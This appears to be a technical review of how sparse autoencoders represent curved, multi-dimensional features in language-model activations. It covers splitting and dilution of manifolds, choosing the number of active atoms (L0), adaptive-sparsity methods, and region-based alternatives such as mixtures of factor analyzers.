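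The coherence condition is strict. For a circle, with k = 2, every pair of atoms in the dictionary must have an absolute cosine below 1/3, and for k = 8 the limit is 1/15. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* grouped the atoms of a published Mistral-7B SAE by similarity and found clusters linked by cosines of at least 0.5, which violates the condition for any k above one. Shattering raises the coherence, because neighbouring atoms along a curve point in similar directions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so capture may still happen when it fails.

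A trained encoder is also much weaker than matching pursuit, because it computes all the strengths in one pass, from one weighted sum per atom, and cannot subtract one atom's contribution before choosing the next. Even with low reconstruction error, the encoder may choose a different code from matching pursuit, because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can represent the same activation accurately in many ways. The theorem therefore shows what a good dictionary would make possible, but not whether training finds such a dictionary or whether the encoder would use it well.

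### Atoms on a circle

How well a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle depends strongly on how many atoms may be active at once. Suppose first that the circle has radius one and is centred on the origin of a plane, and that only one atom may be active, with positive strength. The best atom for a point is the one nearest in angle. If the angle between them is φ, the best strength is cos φ and the error is sin φ. With N evenly spaced atoms, the largest such angle is π/N, so the worst error is sin(π/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 atoms, which give a worst error of 0.098, compared with 0.101 for 31. Keeping it below 0.01 takes 315.

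Now let two atoms be active, and use the three atoms at 120 degrees from the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. A point at angle θ between the first two atoms is exactly

(2/√3)·sin(120° − θ)·u₁ + (2/√3)·sin θ·u₂

and the other two sectors work the same way. Three atoms now reconstruct every point without error, on the circle and everywhere else in the plane.

This solution falls just outside the definition of capture, which allows only two atoms for a circle. Two atoms with positive strengths reach only a wedge narrower than half the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. Any three directions in a plane include two whose absolute cosine is at least 1/2, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem because matching pursuit allows negative strengths, but most SAEs do not. A realistic definition of capture for those SAEs would allow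 somewhat more than k atoms, or up to 2k if each direction needs one atom for its positive side and another for its negative side.

### How splitting grows with dimension

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* generalizes the one-atom case. Take a feature in a k-dimensional subspace whose points lie at distance t from the origin, and let at most s atoms be active for it. If s is smaller than k, reconstructing every point to within ε requires at least

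C·(t/ε)^((k − s)/s)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. For the circle with one active atom the exponent is one, which matches the calculation above. For an eight-dimensional feature with one active atom the exponent is seven, so each halving of the error multiplies the bound by 128. With four active atoms the exponent is one again, and with eight a plain basis is enough if strengths may be negative.

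The proof assumes that the feature fills a whole patch of the sphere of radius t in its subspace. A curve does not fill such a patch, even if it winds through many dimensions. With one active atom, the number of atoms needed for a curve grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so the much faster growth in the proof is a concern for features that vary in many independent ways, not for one-dimensional features such as temperature or age.

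An experiment with artificial data shows the effect of having too few active atoms. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on sums of four features drawn from a list of 256, each with a subspace of one to sixteen dimensions. They then counted the atoms that accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction. With 64 active atoms, a four-dimensional feature used about 8 atoms and a sixteen-dimensional one about 32. That is two per dimension, as expected if each direction needs an atom for either sign. With 32 active atoms, the four-dimensional features still used about 8, but the sixteen-dimensional ones used 647, and the SAE explained 47% of the large features' variance instead of 93%. Splitting is therefore not inevitable for a TopK SAE with enough active atoms.

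### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra atoms

An L1 penalty can favour splitting even without such a shortage. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, which in the three-atom solution varies from 1 at an atom to 2 halfway between two atoms, where both have strength 1. The halfway sum falls to 1.15 with six evenly spaced atoms and to 1.005 with 32. Reconstruction is exact in all three cases, but the penalty keeps shrinking as atoms are added.

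The same paper proves a general version. Suppose the dictionary contains only an orthonormal basis for the feature's k-dimensional subspace, and inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in that subspace. Adding any other direction in the subspace then strictly lowers the average loss if the penalty weight λ is below t/√k. When every basis atom is active on an input, the penalty shrinks each strength by λ, which leaves an error of size λ along every basis direction. A new atom that points diagonally between the basis directions overlaps with all these errors, for a total overlap of λ√k. This exceeds the penalty for activating the atom, which is λ per unit of strength.

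The proof assumes that each input gets its best possible code, which a trained encoder may not find. It also depends on the L1 penalty, so it does not show that extra atoms would lower a TopK SAE's loss. For TopK, the pressure to split comes from the limit on active atoms, which leaves too few to represent all the features in an input.

### Common curves and rare features

An atom used for one manifold can't be used for another feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing a fixed number of atoms among features to minimize the total loss. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature falls like n^−β when it receives n atoms.

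If β is larger than α, extra atoms soon do little to reduce the loss on common features and go to new ones, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, covering common manifolds ever more finely reduces the loss faster than finding new features, so the number found grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)) for a dictionary of N atoms. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were simple on-off features, 100 million atoms covered only 3 million features.

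Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this bad regime, because neither exponent has been measured well. Michaud and colleagues found a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often atoms are active in SAEs trained on a Gemma model, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, imply a negative α in their formula. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, gives 0.07 to 0.34.

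Their more useful finding is that the result changes when a feature varies in strength as well as position. They trained SAEs on points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, instead of on a hollow sphere. The loss stopped improving beyond about two atoms per dimension, and the atoms probably formed a basis, with one atom for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each basis vector. They consider this the more realistic case and the strongest argument against the bad regime.

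The encoder may explain this result. A ReLU atom becomes active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which selects a narrow arc only if all the points are equally far from the origin. At a larger distance, the same threshold selects a wider arc. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU, which both work this way. TopK instead keeps the atoms with the largest activations, so scaling a point barely changes which atoms are active, and the reassuring result may not hold for TopK.

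Atoms in real dictionaries are only moderately crowded. If many atoms covered one curve finely, each would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In some SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 atoms whose cosine with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, and in the SAE they checked, those neighbours never became active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the median cluster of similar atoms had 1.7 times as many atoms as main directions of variation in Mistral-7B, and 2.2 times as many in GPT-2. The cosine test would miss coarse tilings, because seven atoms spread evenly around a circle have neighbouring cosines of just 0.62.

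### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first checked their three regimes on synthetic data built from known manifolds. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips, helices and flat disks, and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They built each data point by adding one point from each of four manifolds, then trained TopK SAEs on two million of these sums. The SAEs had 512 atoms, with between 3 and 25 active per input. To test for capture, they picked the few atoms that best explained each manifold and measured how well those atoms alone reconstructed it.

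Capture worked best at an intermediate sparsity. With too few active atoms, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and each was shattered. With too many, redundant atoms were active at every point. The exact optimum is less clear, because the capture score peaked at around 4 active atoms, while a separate analysis of which atoms occur together gave the cleanest groups at 8 to 16. The second range is easier to reconcile with capture, since the four manifolds present at a time need about ten dimensions in total.

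They then trained SAEs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The five architectures were ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE has a dictionary of nested groups, and the smaller groups learn to reconstruct activations on their own. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. Averaged over manifolds and architectures, the share of variance explained rose with the number of atoms allowed, and levelled off only when that number was well above the dimension of the subspace containing each manifold. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

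On the year prompts, for example, most of the SAEs had some atoms that were active for years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Part of this pattern may come from tokenization. Llama 3 splits a four-digit year after its third digit, so the last token of each prompt was probably the final digit alone, and an atom for the token "7" would look like an atom for years ending in seven. The prompts also differ in ways other than their position on the curve, and some of the extra atoms may encode those differences.

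*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a similar result for months in another model, Mistral-7B. Among 77 SAE atoms that respond to the names of months, the 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the total activation. To address this, the paper makes a group of directions the basic unit, which a later section discusses.

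### Regrouping the pieces

If the pieces of a manifold are scattered over many atoms, perhaps researchers can find the atoms that belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because atoms that span a subspace may be at right angles to one another. Bhalla and colleagues look at which atoms are active together instead, using the Ising model from physics. They reduce each code to a list of signs, with sᵢ = 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit the distribution

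p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when atoms i and j are independent once all the other atoms are known, which removes indirect correlations that a raw count of joint activity would include.

Under capture, the atoms of a group should be active together, so their couplings should be positive. Under shattering, they should exclude one another, so their couplings should be negative. Under dilution, the signs should be mixed. The method therefore first groups atoms by the strength of their couplings, ignoring sign, and then checks that the codes of each group vary in only a few directions.

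A test on nine atoms, the top three for each of colour, day and temperature, compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated the three concepts best. Cosines between atoms failed to separate them. Applied to a whole BatchTopK SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

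Regrouping nine atoms chosen with the help of labels is an easy test, whereas a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has more than 500 million pairs. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call regrouping a workaround. It is least reliable for diluted manifolds, where many atoms take part in several patches and no clean groups exist, and they place current SAEs in this regime.

The signs can also be misleading. Many SAEs need an atom and its opposite to represent the two sides of one direction. These two atoms are never active together, so their coupling is negative. A good basis made of such pairs has mixed signs and twice as many atoms as its subspace has dimensions, so it would look somewhat diluted. Some of the reported dilution could be harmless in this way, but probably not all of it if the groups are ten times too large.

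### Fragments without curvature

Splitting can also have causes other than curvature. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces some of it to SAEs encoding neighbouring data points separately. In an image model, one object usually covers many adjacent patches, but an ordinary SAE encodes each patch on its own and sums the loss over patches. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't reward using the same atom across a whole lawn. In practice, a "grass" atom is inactive on some patches of the lawn, and other atoms are active there instead.

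Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part, which it predicts from the surrounding patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. The loss penalizes differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches. On artificial images built from known, fixed directions, Spatial-SAE recovered the true features better than a standard SAE in about 96% of matched comparisons. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, it raised TopK SAEs' score for matching labelled objects from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction got worse, mostly for fine detail.

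The artificial features were perfectly linear, but the standard SAEs still recovered them less well. So a concept scattered over several atoms might be a curved manifold, or a straight direction that the training objective handles badly. Telling these apart requires looking at the activations as well as the atoms. Mencattini and colleagues studied only images, but ordinary SAEs for language models also treat each token separately.

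### What the fragments preserve

Bhalla and colleagues view an atom that is active for the 1980s as a correct but partial description, which it is a mistake to treat as a complete concept. If an SAE reconstructs every point on a manifold to within ε, the distance between any two reconstructed points differs from the true distance by at most 2ε. A circle is therefore reconstructed as a slightly distorted circle, however many atoms the SAE uses. Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs on the same inputs. Individual atoms matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the codes as a whole agreed closely on points from a given manifold. The view that atoms are partial descriptions may help explain why steering with single atoms is unreliable and why repeated training runs give different atoms, which later sections examine.

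This defence holds only where reconstruction is good, and the usual scores can hide local failures because they average over all tokens. Bhalla and colleagues set out to analyse SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance, but the unexplained part could include most of a rare manifold. In the experiment with artificial data, the TopK SAE with too few active atoms spread each sixteen-dimensional feature over hundreds of atoms and still lost about half of the variance, so regrouping the atoms could not have recovered the full shape. Anyone relying on the fragments needs to measure reconstruction on the manifold in question.

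## Should the number of active features vary from token to token?

A TopK SAE activates the same number of atoms on every token, whether the token is a full stop or the last word of a difficult argument. Nearly all of its codes therefore lie in strata of dimension k, except when fewer than k atoms have positive values. TopK suits data whose pieces all have the same dimension, which isn't true of the needle through a sheet of paper, where the needle is one-dimensional and the paper is two-dimensional. The other common SAEs let the number of active atoms vary, which usually helps, but that number doesn't measure local dimension.

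### One k for unequal tokens

Suppose 90% of tokens have 10 active features and the other 10% have 100. Setting k to the mean, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, allows 1,900 active atoms in a batch of 100 tokens, exactly as many as there are active features. But each of the 90 simple tokens gets 9 atoms too many, and each of the 10 complex tokens gets 81 too few. Both errors total 810 atoms, so 43% of the atoms are on the wrong tokens.

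If the features are at right angles and all have strength one, this SAE can reconstruct the simple tokens exactly but loses 81% of the squared length of every complex one. Raising k to 100 would fix the complex tokens but give every simple token 90 more atoms than it needs. Because the SAE must activate these extra atoms, it will use them to fit noise or to split real features into pieces.

### Rules that let the count vary

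Sparsity rules differ in how they allocate active atoms among tokens. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) represents the encoder's values as a grid with one row per token and one column per atom, where the SAE may keep only a limited number of cells. TopK keeps the k largest values in each row. Feature Choice keeps the largest values in each column, so each atom gets a quota of tokens. Mutual Choice keeps the largest values anywhere in the grid, which is essentially the BatchTopK rule.

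| Rule | What limits activity | Active atoms per token |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | A fixed number for each token | Always k |
| BatchTopK and Mutual Choice | A total for the batch | Varies around a chosen mean |
| Feature Choice | A quota of tokens for each atom | Varies around a chosen mean |
| ReLU with L1 | A penalty on total strength | Varies, with no set mean |
| JumpReLU | A threshold for each atom, plus a penalty | Varies, with no set mean |

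On GPT-2 activations, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. The start-of-text token is an extreme example of why, since its activation is always the same and an SAE could reconstruct it with one dedicated atom, while TopK uses k. Feature Choice also prevents dead atoms by ensuring that every atom is active somewhere in each batch. Its quotas have to be unequal, though. Equal quotas lowered the model's recovered performance by more than ten percentage points compared with quotas that fall roughly in inverse proportion to an atom's rank, as word frequencies do.

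Batch-wide rules assume that a larger value matters more, whichever token or atom it belongs to. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call the resulting problem an "activation lottery", in which rare atoms with large values crowd out more informative ones with small values. They propose choosing the active atoms from a shortlist made for the whole batch. The length of the shortlist controls how much tokens can differ in which atoms they use.

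The example above shows how the assumption can fail. If every activation has length one, each feature has a strength of about 0.32 in a token with 10 equally strong features, and 0.1 in a token with 100. With 16,384 random atoms in 768 dimensions, interference alone would give about 46 inactive atoms per token a value above 0.1. A trained encoder can suppress some of this interference, but without that suppression, much of the allowance meant for complex tokens would go to atoms that should be off. JumpReLU is less affected by this interference because it compares each atom's value only with that atom's own threshold.

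### Predicting the count from the text

Another approach is to estimate how many atoms a token needs before choosing them. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) base this estimate on the difficulty of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini score passages from 0 to 10 on six weighted criteria, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation of the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the scores was 0.72. A small neural network reached only 0.74, so a linear probe seems to be enough.

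An S-shaped curve turns the predicted score c into a number of atoms:

k = 20 + 300 / (1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

A score of 0 sets k to 34 atoms, a score of 5 sets it to 170, and a score of 10 sets it to 306. The SAE then applies TopK with that k. Yao and colleagues first train the SAE with the probe frozen, then train both together, with a penalty that keeps the probe's weights close to their original values.

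The AdaptiveK experiments covered eight language models, from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with a smaller experiment on BERT and T5. With 16,384 atoms, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other kinds of SAE at equal sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, it also scored 0.62 on a test of changing one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without changing the others, while TopK scored substantially lower at similar sparsity.

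These gains are hard to attribute to the complexity score. Yao and colleagues varied the steepness of the curve on Gemma 2 2B. With a shallow curve, k ranged from 143 to 225, with a mean of 188, and the SAE explained 73.8% of the variance. With a steep curve, k ranged from 58 to 315, with a mean of 232, and the SAE explained 74.2%. In another experiment, raising the mean from 214 to 313 increased the variance explained from 74.3% to 76.8%. At that rate, the steeper curve's 44 extra atoms alone should have added about one percentage point, more than the 0.4 points observed, so the wider spread in k seems to have contributed nothing.

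The small training set also limits the comparison with other SAEs. Yao and colleagues trained every SAE on only 250,000 activations, one per passage, whereas the standard benchmark SAEs use 500 million. Using the same training set for all of them is fair, but the ranking could change with more data.

### Is text complexity a proxy for local dimension?

There is some reason to expect a connection. Difficult text probably brings more concepts into play, and Curry and colleagues found higher local dimension in their game-playing agent when the scene was crowded. But the complexity score differs from local dimension in several ways:

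- It describes a passage, while local dimension describes the neighbourhood of one activation. "The" and "acetylcarnitine" can appear side by side in a biochemistry abstract.
- It measures how hard a text is for a reader. A formulaic legal notice may be hard to read and still produce activations that vary little, while simple small talk could range over many topics.
- The probe reads one direction in activation space, so all activations at the same position along that direction get the same k. Two strata of very different dimension can both cross that position.

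Yao and colleagues also report k at several positions in the text for Gemma 2 9B, where it rose only from 267 at the tenth token to 290 at the thousandth. They present this stability as evidence that the method works for any token. It could also mean that k mostly tracks the general character of the text, although averages at each position may hide large differences between individual tokens. Yao and colleagues do not compare k with an estimate of local dimension or with the number of atoms each token needs to reach a fixed error, either of which would be a direct test.

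Other methods choose k without scoring the text. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a small network to predict k from the activation itself and penalizes it when the average k exceeds a budget. Late in training, it freezes the network and applies an ordinary TopK with the predicted k, rounded. k then depends on what reduces reconstruction error, which is closer to the quantity of interest than reading difficulty is.

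Lee and colleagues, in their work on quasi-orthogonality, use the length of each activation to choose how many features are active. If atoms are almost at right angles, the sum of their squared strengths roughly equals the squared length of the activation, so the encoder activates enough atoms to match it. Their SAEs have no k to tune and reconstruct activations about as well as TopK SAEs. However, their error bound is useful only if the largest cosine between two atoms is below about 1/h, where h is the number of atoms in the dictionary. For 16,384 atoms, that is 0.00006. The approximation can also fail for curved features. If three atoms 120 degrees apart represent the unit circle, the squared strengths at a point halfway between two atoms add up to two, although the point's squared length is one.

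### What goes wrong when L0 is wrong

Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that SAEs with a higher or lower L0 learn the wrong atoms.

They tested this with artificial activations built from known directions at right angles to one another. The smallest case had five features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The atoms for the other four features drifted towards the first feature's direction. When they made the correlations negative, the atoms drifted away from it, so each contained a negative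 component of that direction.

A two-feature example shows why training rewards this. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with B on another 40%, always at strength one, and only one atom may be active. If the atom represents A alone, the reconstruction omits B on every token that contains both, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the atom towards B, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error on tokens with A alone but lowers it much more on tokens with both, so the average falls to 0.154.

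Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for a simplified TopK SAE. If an atom is sometimes active on tokens where another feature is present but has been cut off, tilting the atom slightly towards that feature lowers the error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training moves away from it. The proof omits the constant vector b_dec, which in a real SAE can absorb the average contribution of the missing features. This omission probably explains why the theorem predicts mixing even when the features are uncorrelated, while the atoms in their experiments did not mix in that case.

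Setting L0 too high does less damage than setting it too low. In a model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an L0 of 18 produced some mixed atoms but also many correct ones, while an L0 of 5 distorted every atom. An SAE that started with too many active atoms and gradually moved to the right number still learned the correct features, but one that started with too few did not fully recover.

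At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE also had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the correct dictionary with the same limit (4.88). Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error at low L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct one.

### Finding the right average

The true features of real models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms. If many atoms partly contain the same common feature, they point in more similar directions and this average rises. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

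In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that involve predicting a label from a few atoms. The estimated right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is roughly 200 to 250, but many public SAEs, including ones for larger models, have an L0 below 100. AdaptiveK's mean L0 of 214 on Gemma 2 2B is in the estimated range, so part of its advantage on the fact-changing test may come from a suitable average L0.

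The proxy is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are almost flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also assume linear features throughout. If an SAE covered a curved feature with many similar atoms, the cosines between those atoms would be higher at any L0, but a few such features would hardly change an average over the 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 atoms.

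The best L0 also depends on the size of the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 atoms for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. An optimal L0 of 200 therefore depends on both the dictionary's size and the network.

### One average, many counts

The right number of active atoms can differ between tokens, even when the average across tokens is correct. In the five-feature experiment, the correct average was two, but a token could have anywhere from zero to five active features. BatchTopK could vary the number of active atoms from token to token.

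TopK with k = 2 would still reward mixing there, even though 2 is the correct average. If the features were independent, about 32% of tokens would have three or more active, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof needs only some such tokens. In the example with 10 and 100 features, the reward disappears only at k = 100, which gives most tokens ten times as many atoms as they need. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately and expect it to behave like BatchTopK, but their theorem suggests that it would do worse when counts vary widely.

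Individual atoms may also need different thresholds. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some atoms appeared to be active too often and others too rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is why JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each atom's threshold separately, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

### Concepts of unequal dimension

The dimension of individual concepts can vary too. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the assumptions of each kind of SAE from the region of activation space where one of its atoms is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU atom is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. Whether a TopK atom is active depends on which other atoms have larger values, so a TopK SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it gives every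 concept the same number of atoms.

To test the second point, they generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, representing concepts of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more atoms for the larger clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them at most settings. In another test, on clusters in a plane, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did badly on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. An SAE can therefore adapt the number of atoms it uses and still fail because of the shape of the regions where its atoms activate.

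Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which compares an activation with a set of learned points instead of directions. Closer points get larger strengths, distant ones get zero, and the strengths always sum to one. The number of active atoms can vary, and at one setting it matched the dimension of each of the five clusters almost exactly. SpaDE also isolated the cluster that ReLU and JumpReLU had failed to isolate.

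The strengths add up to one, so two active atoms produce a line segment, three produce a triangle, and j produce a piece of dimension j − 1. Bhalla and colleagues draw the same contrast more generally, between SAEs that treat concepts as directions, which reconstruct activations inside a cone, and models that treat concepts as points, which reconstruct them inside a bounded shape with those points as corners.

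Each artificial point belonged to only one cluster, and the case against TopK would be weaker if activations were sums of many concepts. Suppose a token contains 30 concepts, each equally likely to have one dimension or three. The total averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a fixed k would be only slightly off for most tokens. Fixing k matters most when one concept dominates an activation or when the number of concepts varies a lot between tokens.

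### L0 is not local dimension

L0 can be much larger than the local dimension. For example, 32 atoms spaced evenly around a circle of radius one in a plane can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. Each atom's strength is (cos φ)/8 if that is positive and zero otherwise, where φ is the angle between the point and the atom. At almost every point 16 atoms are active, but the circle is one-dimensional, so a single angle determines all 16 strengths. If the radius also varies, the dimension rises to two and L0 stays at 16.

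The same circle has an L0 of two with three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, and an L0 of one if the SAE approximates each point with its nearest atom. L0 can be smaller than the local dimension of the data. For example, if an SAE covers an eight-dimensional ball with patches and activates one atom per patch, L0 is one everywhere. The number of active atoms limits the dimension of each piece of the reconstruction, but the model's activations may vary in directions that the SAE misses.

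Atoms whose strengths are tied together also raise L0 without adding dimensions. In the extreme case, a TopK SAE can use 64 atoms on the start-of-text token, even though that token's activation never varies and its local dimension is therefore zero. A change in L0 between two tokens therefore does not show that they lie in strata of different dimension.

Estimating local dimension from an SAE requires collecting nearby activations and counting the independent directions in which their reconstructions vary. On a short arc of the circle with 32 atoms, this count is one, however many atoms are active. The estimate misses any variation the SAE fails to reconstruct, and on a shattered curve the reconstruction jumps between atoms instead of varying smoothly, so the estimate needs checking against the original activations. For models that select blocks of directions, counting the dimensions in use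 within each block comes closer to local dimension than counting single atoms.

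## Can activation space be divided into regions, each with its own linear model?

An SAE uses one dictionary for every activation. Alternatively, one can divide activation space into regions and fit a small linear model in each, so that activations for a word in a film review and a word in a legal contract need not share any directions. K-subspaces and other clustering methods from signal processing do this, and two research groups have tried the approach on language models. Their regions are useful for describing and steering activations, but neither group has shown that the regions are strata of different dimension.

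### Seven small dictionaries

To test directly whether activations form a stratified space, Li and Sarwate built a mixture of experts, which combines several specialist models and uses a gating network to set each one's weight on a given input. The specialists are seven dictionaries of 32 atoms each. The first may use 8 atoms per activation, the next 12, and so on up to 32. If activations lie in strata of different dimension, those from a low-dimensional stratum should rely mainly on the dictionaries that use few atoms.

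The gating works like attention in a transformer. A learned matrix turns the activation z into a shorter vector q, and each dictionary e has a learned vector kₑ of the same length Q. The dictionary's score is

q · kₑ / √Q

A softmax converts the seven scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the seven reconstructions. All seven dictionaries can therefore contribute to the reconstruction of a single activation.

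Li and Sarwate took 500 texts from each of six sources: three collections of film reviews, plus Amazon reviews, tweets and news articles. They ran the texts through several language models, kept the last-layer activations and sorted them into strata. They fixed the number of strata at five to make the results easier to analyse. They estimated each stratum's dimension by counting the main directions of variation needed to explain 75% of its variance. They also calculated the average number of atoms the dictionaries used in each stratum, weighted by the gating. The table lists the estimated dimension, followed by the average number of atoms in brackets. The stratum numbers are only labels.

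| Stratum | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 (20.7) | 2 (18.4) | 4 (21.0) |
| 1 | 11 (20.2) | 16 (18.6) | 9 (17.0) |
| 2 | 10 (19.7) | 4 (11.7) | 3 (21.3) |
| 3 | 13 (20.5) | 16 (19.1) | 12 (20.4) |
| 4 | 5 (19.5) | 13 (17.1) | 8 (22.9) |

Li and Sarwate conclude that the activations form strata of different dimensions. The dimensions range from 2 to 16, and texts from similar sources tend to share a stratum.

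### Why this is weak evidence for strata

If the dictionaries had specialized by dimension, the two numbers in each cell, estimated dimension and atoms used, would rise and fall together. In Llama, strata 0 and 1 have estimated dimensions of 2 and 16 but use almost the same number of atoms, and stratum 2 has a higher dimension than stratum 0 but uses far fewer atoms. In the DeepSeek model, higher-dimensional strata use, if anything, fewer atoms. The two orderings agree only in RoBERTa, where the number of atoms barely changes. Weighting all seven dictionaries equally would give an average of exactly 20 atoms, so RoBERTa's range of 19.5 to 20.7 means that the gating hardly distinguishes between the dictionaries.

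This is not very surprising, because a dictionary allowed 32 atoms can do anything it could with 8, and Li and Sarwate describe no penalty for using the denser dictionaries. Training therefore doesn't push the gating network to send simple texts to the sparse ones.

The match between strata and sources also has a simpler explanation. Tweets differ from IMDB reviews in length, topic and punctuation, and a single dictionary with a few atoms for those properties would produce similar clusters. Li and Sarwate also chose five strata in advance, so the analysis could not have found a different number, such as one or fifty.

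The estimated dimensions depend on the 75% threshold. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimates dimension in a similar way, from each token embedding's nearest neighbours, and reports that the absolute values change with the threshold while the overall trends stay similar. The effect can be large: if the variance along the i-th main direction of a 768-dimensional cloud is proportional to 1/i, it takes 126 directions to explain 75% of the variance and 536 to explain 95%. The count also covers a whole stratum at once, so it includes curvature and any differences between the sources in that stratum, and it measures overall spread more than local dimension.

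The most useful test would compare the mixture with a single dictionary of 7 × 32 = 224 atoms. Li and Sarwate report neither a single-dictionary baseline nor the mixture's reconstruction error, so we can't tell whether seven dictionaries describe these activations better than one.

### The mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead adapt a statistical model from the 1990s, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It builds on factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. In an MFA, each region of activation space has its own factor analysis. The model assumes that an activation arises in three steps:

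1. Pick a region k, with probability πₖ.
2. Draw R hidden factors, collected in a vector z, from independent normal distributions with mean zero and variance one.
3. Compute x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, and Wₖ is a matrix with R columns, called loadings. Each loading is a direction in which activations vary inside that region. The last term, ε, is independent noise in each coordinate, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. The activations in region k then follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance

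Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

Such a Gaussian extends in R directions and has only noise in the others. This restriction greatly reduces the number of parameters. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so an unrestricted covariance would need about 8.4 million parameters per region, whereas ten loading vectors need 40,960.

To analyse an activation, the model works backwards. It first calculates each region's responsibility, which is the probability that the activation came from that region:

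Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

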